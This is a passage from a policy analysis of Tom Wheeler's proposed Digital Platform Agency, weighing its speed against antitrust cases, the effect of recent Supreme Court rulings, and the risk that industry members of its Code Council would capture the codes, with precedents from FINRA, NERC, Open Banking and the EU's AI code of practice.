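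### Antitrust's clock and the agency's

In the webinar, Verveer gave two examples of how slow antitrust can be. The AT&T case took seven and a half years from complaint to settlement, and the Microsoft case took about six years, including appeals. Scott Morton said nobody wanted to wait seven and a half years for an answer on Google. The Justice Department sued Google four weeks later, on October 20, 2020.

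Judge Amit Mehta held the trial in late 2023, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized search, and decided on remedies on September 2, 2025. He restricted the contracts that had made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell Chrome. The case had taken four years and ten months by then, and Google appealed, so it was quicker than the older cases only if appeals are left out.

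The market also changed during the case, as the 2020 paper had warned. ChatGPT appeared two years after the complaint, and by the remedies stage Mehta had to consider chatbots as possible rivals to search. He extended the restrictions to Google's own AI app, so the delay did not make the case pointless. His order also relies on a committee of technical experts to help supervise the data sharing for six years. This supports the argument that courts need specialist help to manage access, but it also shows that a court can arrange some of that help without a new agency.

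The DPA's procedure would allow nine months for a code, plus a final review with no deadline. If that review took three months, a code would take a year, before any challenge in court. In a Brookings webinar, Overton warned that litigation over the agency's decisions could take years, with a bad rule harming consumers in the meantime. Kimmelman agreed that companies would sue, but said a proposed rule would show the market what the agency expected even while the courts considered it.

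Wheeler's FCC adopted its net neutrality rules in February 2015, and an appeals court upheld them in June 2016, about 16 months later. If a challenge to the code took as long, the total, including the year for the code, would be about 28 months, roughly half the time the Google case took to reach a remedy. The net neutrality rules also applied during the lawsuit, whereas Google could keep its contracts until the judge ordered otherwise. A code can cover several companies at once.

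But the FCC voted to repeal its rules in December 2017 under the next chairman, before the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's final appeal in November 2018. An agency that can write a code in a year can repeal it about as quickly, while a court's antitrust order is harder for a new administration to undo.

The estimate also leaves out the time needed to create the agency. Britain announced its Digital Markets Unit in 2019, but its powers took effect only in January 2025. The regulator designated Google's search business for special rules that October, a month after Mehta's decision, and designation alone imposed no duties. A regulator that already has its powers can probably act faster than an antitrust case, but a country that must first pass a law may not.

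### What the Supreme Court changed

Two later rulings weaken the kind of agency Wheeler designed. The first, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), ended Chevron deference, the 40-year-old rule that judges should generally accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

In *Around the halls* (Malamud and Kerry, 2024), a collection of reactions from Brookings scholars, Wheeler predicted "judicially imposed uncertainty" as judges without expertise ruled on questions they had never considered. He noted that Congress could avoid this by writing precise laws, but that laws often need some ambiguity to pass, and vague wording lets an agency keep up with technology. He was discussing regulation in general and did not mention the DPA, but his comment describes a serious problem for it, because the 2020 plan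 asks Congress to make the companies' obligations "as general and flexible as circumstances permit".

In 2016 an appeals court relied on *Chevron* to uphold the FCC's net neutrality rules, adopted under Wheeler. The FCC adopted similar rules in 2024, but in January 2025 another appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike them down.

Congress can still avoid this problem by clearly delegating decisions to the agency. Mark MacCarthy, writing in the same collection, pointed to a passage in which the Court said that Congress may do this. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its delegated authority and acted reasonably. *After Chevron* (2024), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, similarly cautions against overstating the decision, since courts must still defer to agencies in many areas.

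The statute creating the DPA should therefore say outright that the agency decides which companies are systemically important. Spiwak objected to that provision, but it may now be the legally safest part of the plan. The duty of care is more open to legal challenge because it comes from judge-made law. Unless Congress clearly lets the agency define the duty, judges will probably consider themselves the experts on what it means.

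In the second ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause, overruling a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision formally covers only the FTC. But its reasoning probably extends to any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues in federal court. The DPA would issue rules and decide cases, so the president could probably remove its commissioners without cause, whatever terms Congress gave them.

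Wheeler had already seen the FCC lose its independence in practice. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. Wheeler called the requirement "unprecedented", according to Communications Daily's *Latest Trump Order Could Slow Aggressive Agenda at FCC* (2025). At an advocacy group's hearing that November, he said the FCC was meant to be an "amphibian" between the administration and Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Former Officials* (2025) reports that speakers there accused the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, of having "obliterated" the agency's credibility as an independent regulator. Brookings' *The Trump FCC’s regulatory guile* (2026) notes that the FCC has since removed the word "independent" from its description of itself.

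These events strengthen Ford's criticism, because a commission built like the FCC would be open to the same pressure. In the 2020 webinar, a viewer asked whether a three-member commission with two members from one party would become a tool for political meddling and censorship. Kimmelman replied that every agency has this problem and that the DPA would not regulate content. His first point still holds as a comparison, since the FTC would be no more independent. But even if the new agency had no formal power over content, a president who controlled it could threaten a platform with a competition or privacy case to influence what it publishes.

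Congress still has some ways to limit the president's control over the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could require a minimum number of commissioners before the agency acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. On a three-member commission, the latter would require a unanimous vote. That would give the minority party's commissioner a veto, if the president had left one in office, but it would also slow the agency.

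## Would the companies end up writing their own rules?

The companies that the agency oversees could also gain influence over it. Wheeler's main complaint about the digital economy is that companies make its rules. In a 2023 Brookings essay on AI, he wrote that it was "entirely natural that such industry-developed rules would benefit their maker". Yet his plan would give people from the same companies a large part in drafting the codes. Critics on the right and the left have warned of regulatory capture, though not all were discussing his plan.

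### Influence inside the Code Council

Half the members of the 2020 plan's Code Council would represent industry. They could not outvote the public members, but they could probably block a proposal if they voted together. The third appendix to Wheeler and his co-authors' paper, *A New Approach to Regulation* (2020), requires a majority vote of the Council to request a new code, so at least one industry member would have to agree. The paper gives no voting rule for recommending a finished code.

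Technical knowledge probably matters more than votes. Suppose the Council is drafting a code on how Facebook must connect to rival social networks. Facebook's engineers know what is possible, what it would cost and which version would help rivals least. The public members would also be experts and could call on the agency's staff, but they would be judging systems they had never worked on. Facebook could accept a code that looks strict, knowing the required connection is too slow to be useful.

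Wheeler and his co-authors do not say who would choose the members, whether public members would be paid, or whether someone with industry funding could hold a public seat. They knew that money can distort expert advice, because they complain in the same appendix about Washington commentators who serve "often-undisclosed corporate sponsors". Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Meta are among its donors. Wheeler has still criticized all three, but a statute would need to specify whether a scholar at such an institution can represent the public.

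Spiwak expected fights over the seats on the Council and thought the potential for capture was high. His best point is that "future disruptive innovators", companies that do not exist yet, would never get a seat, and that incumbents would exploit their absence.

If the Council had been appointed in 2021, it would probably have included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. OpenAI had no mass consumer product until late 2022, so it would have had little claim to a seat while the Council wrote its first codes. It might have joined a year or two later, as seats turned over, but by then the older companies would have helped settle the basic definitions. A newcomer without a seat could still petition for a code or comment on a draft, if it had the staff to do so.

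Spiwak also called the cooperation with industry "mere window dressing" for an "omnipotent regulator", which is hard to reconcile with his warning about capture. If the agency can ignore the Council, companies gain little by controlling the Council unless they also win over the commissioners. That is possible, but companies can try it at any agency.

### Is a specialized agency easier to capture?

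Many free-market writers think regulators are normally captured by the industries they oversee. Thierer has argued since at least 2010 that regulated industries often end up steering their agencies. His later co-author Neil Chilson, a former FTC official, applied the argument to digital regulators in the Technology Policy Institute's *Does Big Tech Need its Own Regulator?* He said that all agencies tend toward capture, but specialized ones more than general ones. A few companies have a lot to gain from a narrow agency's decisions and will lobby hard, while the costs are spread across a public that hardly notices them.

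The economists Scott Morton and Zingales had already answered Chilson in a reply to one of his newspaper articles. They agreed that capture is a real drawback, but said his argument would also justify abolishing the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which drug companies and financial firms have probably captured to some degree. They thought the useful comparison was between an imperfect regulator and unregulated monopolies.

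They were defending the Stigler Center's plan, not Wheeler's, which had different protections. One option was to put the digital authority inside the FTC and rotate staff between it and the FTC's antitrust and consumer protection work, so that nobody dealt with the same companies for too long. They also wanted stricter limits on officials moving to and from industry. Wheeler's agency would need such limits even more, because it would stand alone and recruit from the digital economy, but he and his co-authors propose none.

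Wheeler's own career offers some evidence on both sides. Axios' *Ex-FCC chief* (2018) reports his advice that technology companies should compromise on regulation, as the cable and wireless industries had when he lobbied for them. He argued that those industries resisted federal rules at first and then benefited greatly from the certainty. A suspicious reader could take this as a lobbyist's advice on profiting from regulation. But former lobbyists do not always favor their old industries as regulators. As FCC chairman, Wheeler imposed net neutrality and privacy rules on the companies he had once represented, despite their opposition.

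### Critics who wanted tougher action

The economist Hal Singer made the objection that fits Wheeler's plan most closely. In a tweet on September 20, 2020, which Spiwak quotes, Singer supported a digital agency but thought it "a mistake to allow the tech industry to develop the regulation". Spiwak does not say what Singer was answering, but it was probably Wheeler's plan, which had appeared a month before the tweet and was the subject of a Brookings webinar three days after it.

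Taken literally, Singer's remark overstates industry's role, because companies would share the drafting and the agency could change the result. But whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else argues about. The agency could write that draft itself and let companies comment, as regulators ordinarily do. Singer's objection therefore applies to the Code Council, and Congress could address it and still create the agency.

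Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, objected to the agency itself. ProMarket's *What Should the Biden Administration's Antitrust Agenda Look Like?* (2020) calls her a leading voice in the New Brandeis movement, which campaigns for much stronger antitrust enforcement. In October 2020 she tweeted that a new specialized agency would be "MORE likely to be captured" and that a digital regulator might look stronger but was "definitely weaker".

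According to Roberts (2020), in *Is it time for a new agency to oversee Big Tech?*, Teachout's comments followed a New York Times article about growing support for a technology regulator, just after the Justice Department sued Google. She was not responding to Wheeler in particular, and Roberts names the economist Jason Furman among the supporters but does not mention him. Teachout also warned that some supporters might have other agendas and that the regulator's authority would be uncertain. Five months later, Spiwak used her remark to criticize Wheeler's plan, although he opposed the tougher antitrust laws that her movement wanted.

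Teachout and Chilson prefer general agencies for the same reason, and it is plausible. But a general agency can also fall short. In January 2013 the FTC closed its investigation of Google without suing, although its competition staff had recommended a lawsuit over several practices.

Sarah Miller, who led the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, responded to the same calls for a regulator by complaining that antitrust had been "stuffed in a closet for the last 40 years". She did not mention regulatory capture or reject regulation. In the tweet that Roberts reproduces, she praised a congressman for showing that "antitrust + reg" was essential, which is close to Wheeler's position that the two should work side by side.

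The government has since enforced antitrust law much more, but the Google and Meta rulings of 2025 disappointed supporters of aggressive enforcement, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *After Google and Meta* (2026). Miller could fairly reply that decades of narrow court decisions made these cases harder to win. That is a reason to change the antitrust laws, but also a reason to add a regulator.

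Public Knowledge, a consumer group that Kimmelman used to run, supports a digital regulator and proposes a different protection. Its *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024) argues that Congress should leave the powers of other federal agencies and the states intact, in case the new agency fails to act or abuses its position. If companies captured the regulator, the FTC or a state attorney general could still sue them, which would limit the damage from capture but not make it less likely.

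### The threat behind the codes

To keep companies from writing their own rules, Wheeler and his co-authors rely mainly on the agency's power over the Council. The Council only recommends a code, and the agency can reject it, rewrite it line by line or make rules without it. They expect companies to cooperate because of "the threat of independent regulatory action". In the webinar, Kimmelman said the aim was for companies and others to agree on standards "with just a regulatory stick over their head".

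Spiwak quotes Kimmelman's remark that the FTC lacked "a big stick" as evidence that the cooperation was a pretense, but Kimmelman was talking about the FTC's weak power to make rules, not about capture. A few minutes earlier in the Brookings webinar, Kimmelman did predict that companies would try to get "whatever suits their own purposes" from any agency. He said the new agency would have to deal with their political power, but he did not explain how.

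In an earlier paper of his own, *Key Elements and Functions of a New Digital Regulatory Agency*, Kimmelman wrote that Congress should define the agency's powers precisely to avoid "agency capture" and other familiar weaknesses. He listed the tools the agency could use, such as requiring services to connect with each other, and suggested that Congress forbid it to regulate prices. The joint plan of August 2020 instead asks for obligations that are as general as possible. That makes the law easier to adapt, but it also gives a company that influences the agency more room to get the interpretation it wants.

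In the 2024 podcast with Frazier and colleagues, law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked Wheeler about capture, worried that regulation would help large AI companies at the expense of newcomers. Wheeler mocked big companies for claiming to worry about small rivals that, he said, they try to destroy every day. He then repeated the 2020 paper's point that companies object to both tight and flexible rules, and said this had happened to him three times at the FCC. But Rozenshtein was asking about influence, and Wheeler did not discuss who would draft the codes.

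The threat also has practical limits. If the Council failed to agree in its six months, the agency would normally need at least six more to adopt a rule alone. A company that profits from the current situation could gain a year by stalling, unless the agency bypassed the Council from the start. The threat also works only if the commissioners are willing to carry it out. If a president friendly to the platforms controlled the DPA, the companies would have little reason to fear the threat.

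### What happened with earlier codes

Wheeler has used this kind of threat successfully. In November 2013, days after he became FCC chairman, he told wireless carriers they would face regulation unless they added to their voluntary consumer code a commitment to let customers unlock phones they had paid for and use them on another network. The largest carriers agreed within a month.

Some smaller companies never adopted the addition, and the FCC did not follow up with a rule for them. *A New Approach to Regulation* concludes that a voluntary code is only as strong as its weakest participant. The DPA's codes would solve that problem because they would bind everyone and would not need unanimous support. But unlocking was a simple demand that cost the carriers fairly little. Sharing data with rivals could damage a platform's main business, so the threat of a rule might not be enough.

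Their oldest example is the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many governments adopt as law. Incumbents have used that code against a newcomer. In 1980 the association was about to approve plastic electrical conduit, which competed with steel. Steel producers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and they defeated the proposal by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producers were not immune from antitrust law, noting that many state and local governments routinely adopted the code with little or no change.

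Steel producers could not pack the Code Council in this way, because its seats would be fixed. The greater danger is that an agency with a small staff and many codes to review might routinely approve most of what the Council sends it, so its power to edit each line would have little effect.

Congress's auditors have raised a similar concern about finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that the level of SEC oversight had varied and that the SEC should improve it. It recommended a process for examining how FINRA reviews its own rules. Wheeler and his co-authors cite this audit and say their plan builds on such experience, but they add no check on the agency's supervision of the Council. FINRA's board must have more public members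 than industry members, whereas the Code Council would have equal numbers.

Electricity is another of their examples. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 as an industry body with voluntary policies. After the 2003 Northeast blackout, Congress provided for mandatory standards, which NERC drafts and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. The first took effect in 2007. This supports Wheeler's claim that industry expertise can produce binding rules with government backing.

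NERC's record on cold weather is worse. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a much worse freeze cut power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. Mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. The federal commission could have ordered NERC to draft such a standard years earlier, but this backstop did not prevent the delay. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from industry resistance.

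The DPA could rewrite a code itself, which is an improvement because the commission can only approve NERC's standards or send them back. But power companies have a stronger reason to cooperate than platforms do. A failure at one power company can spread to the others, while Facebook is not harmed when a rival cannot connect to it.

The British banks in the Open Banking reform had the same reason to resist as Facebook would. Wheeler and his co-authors blame "industry intransigence" for the failure of an earlier voluntary scheme for sharing customers' data. For the compulsory scheme that followed, the competition authority appointed a trustee who could impose technical standards if the banks disagreed.

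This is their best precedent for avoiding capture, because the regulator overcame companies that did not want to share. It is also the least like the Code Council, because a trustee appointed by the regulator had the final say over the standards, although the banks paid. Giving one person so much power created other problems. An independent review in 2021 found serious weaknesses in the body's governance, and the trustee resigned. Still, a neutral chair with a deciding vote would make the Code Council harder to block than a chair that alternates between industry and the public.

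### Fewer seats for industry

Senators Bennet and Welch kept the Code Council in their 2023 bill but changed its membership. Six of their council's 18 members would have represented digital platforms, six would have come from public interest groups, universities and other independent backgrounds, and six would have been technical experts.

The platforms' representatives would thus have held a third of the seats instead of half, too few to block a majority on their own. But the result would depend on the technical experts. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for the platforms, used to work for them or hope to. If three or four experts sided with the companies, industry would again have about half the votes. A rule against recent employment or funding by a platform would protect the balance better than the number of seats alone, though it would shrink the pool of qualified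 people.

### Europe's code for AI

The nearest working example of Wheeler's idea is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks. The EU's AI Act sets the legal duties for developers of these models, and the code explains how to meet them. The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models.

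The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts. Most were academics, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups commented on three drafts, starting in the autumn of 2024. The process took a little over nine months and missed its legal deadline by ten weeks. Wheeler's 2020 plan allows nine months for drafting and public comment combined.

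Changes to the drafts worried civil society groups. Early versions included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of optional risks. The final code requires these developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights.

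Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that AI developers had privileged access to the drafters, including special workshops. Groups representing authors, publishers and other copyright holders said the final text did too little for them. These complaints show that companies can gain influence without holding seats, but they do not prove that lobbying caused any particular change, since the drafters also had to stay within the Act.

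More than two dozen companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not just write the code for themselves, but it is little evidence of whether other developers weakened parts of it.

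The European Commission could also have set common rules itself if the code had not been ready or adequate by August 2025. The Act's duties for new models took effect that month whether or not a developer signed the code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act, not the code. Companies that signed the code can use it to show how they comply, while others must show compliance another way.

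Wheeler's plan differs from the European code in both drafting and enforcement. Companies would sit on the body that writes the code, and the approved text would bind every company it covers. Neither Meta nor a small developer that had no part in the drafting could have opted out of a DPA code. If large companies shaped the European code to suit themselves, a newcomer could decline to sign and find its own way to meet the Act. Under Wheeler's plan, it would have to persuade the agency to change the code or challenge it in court.
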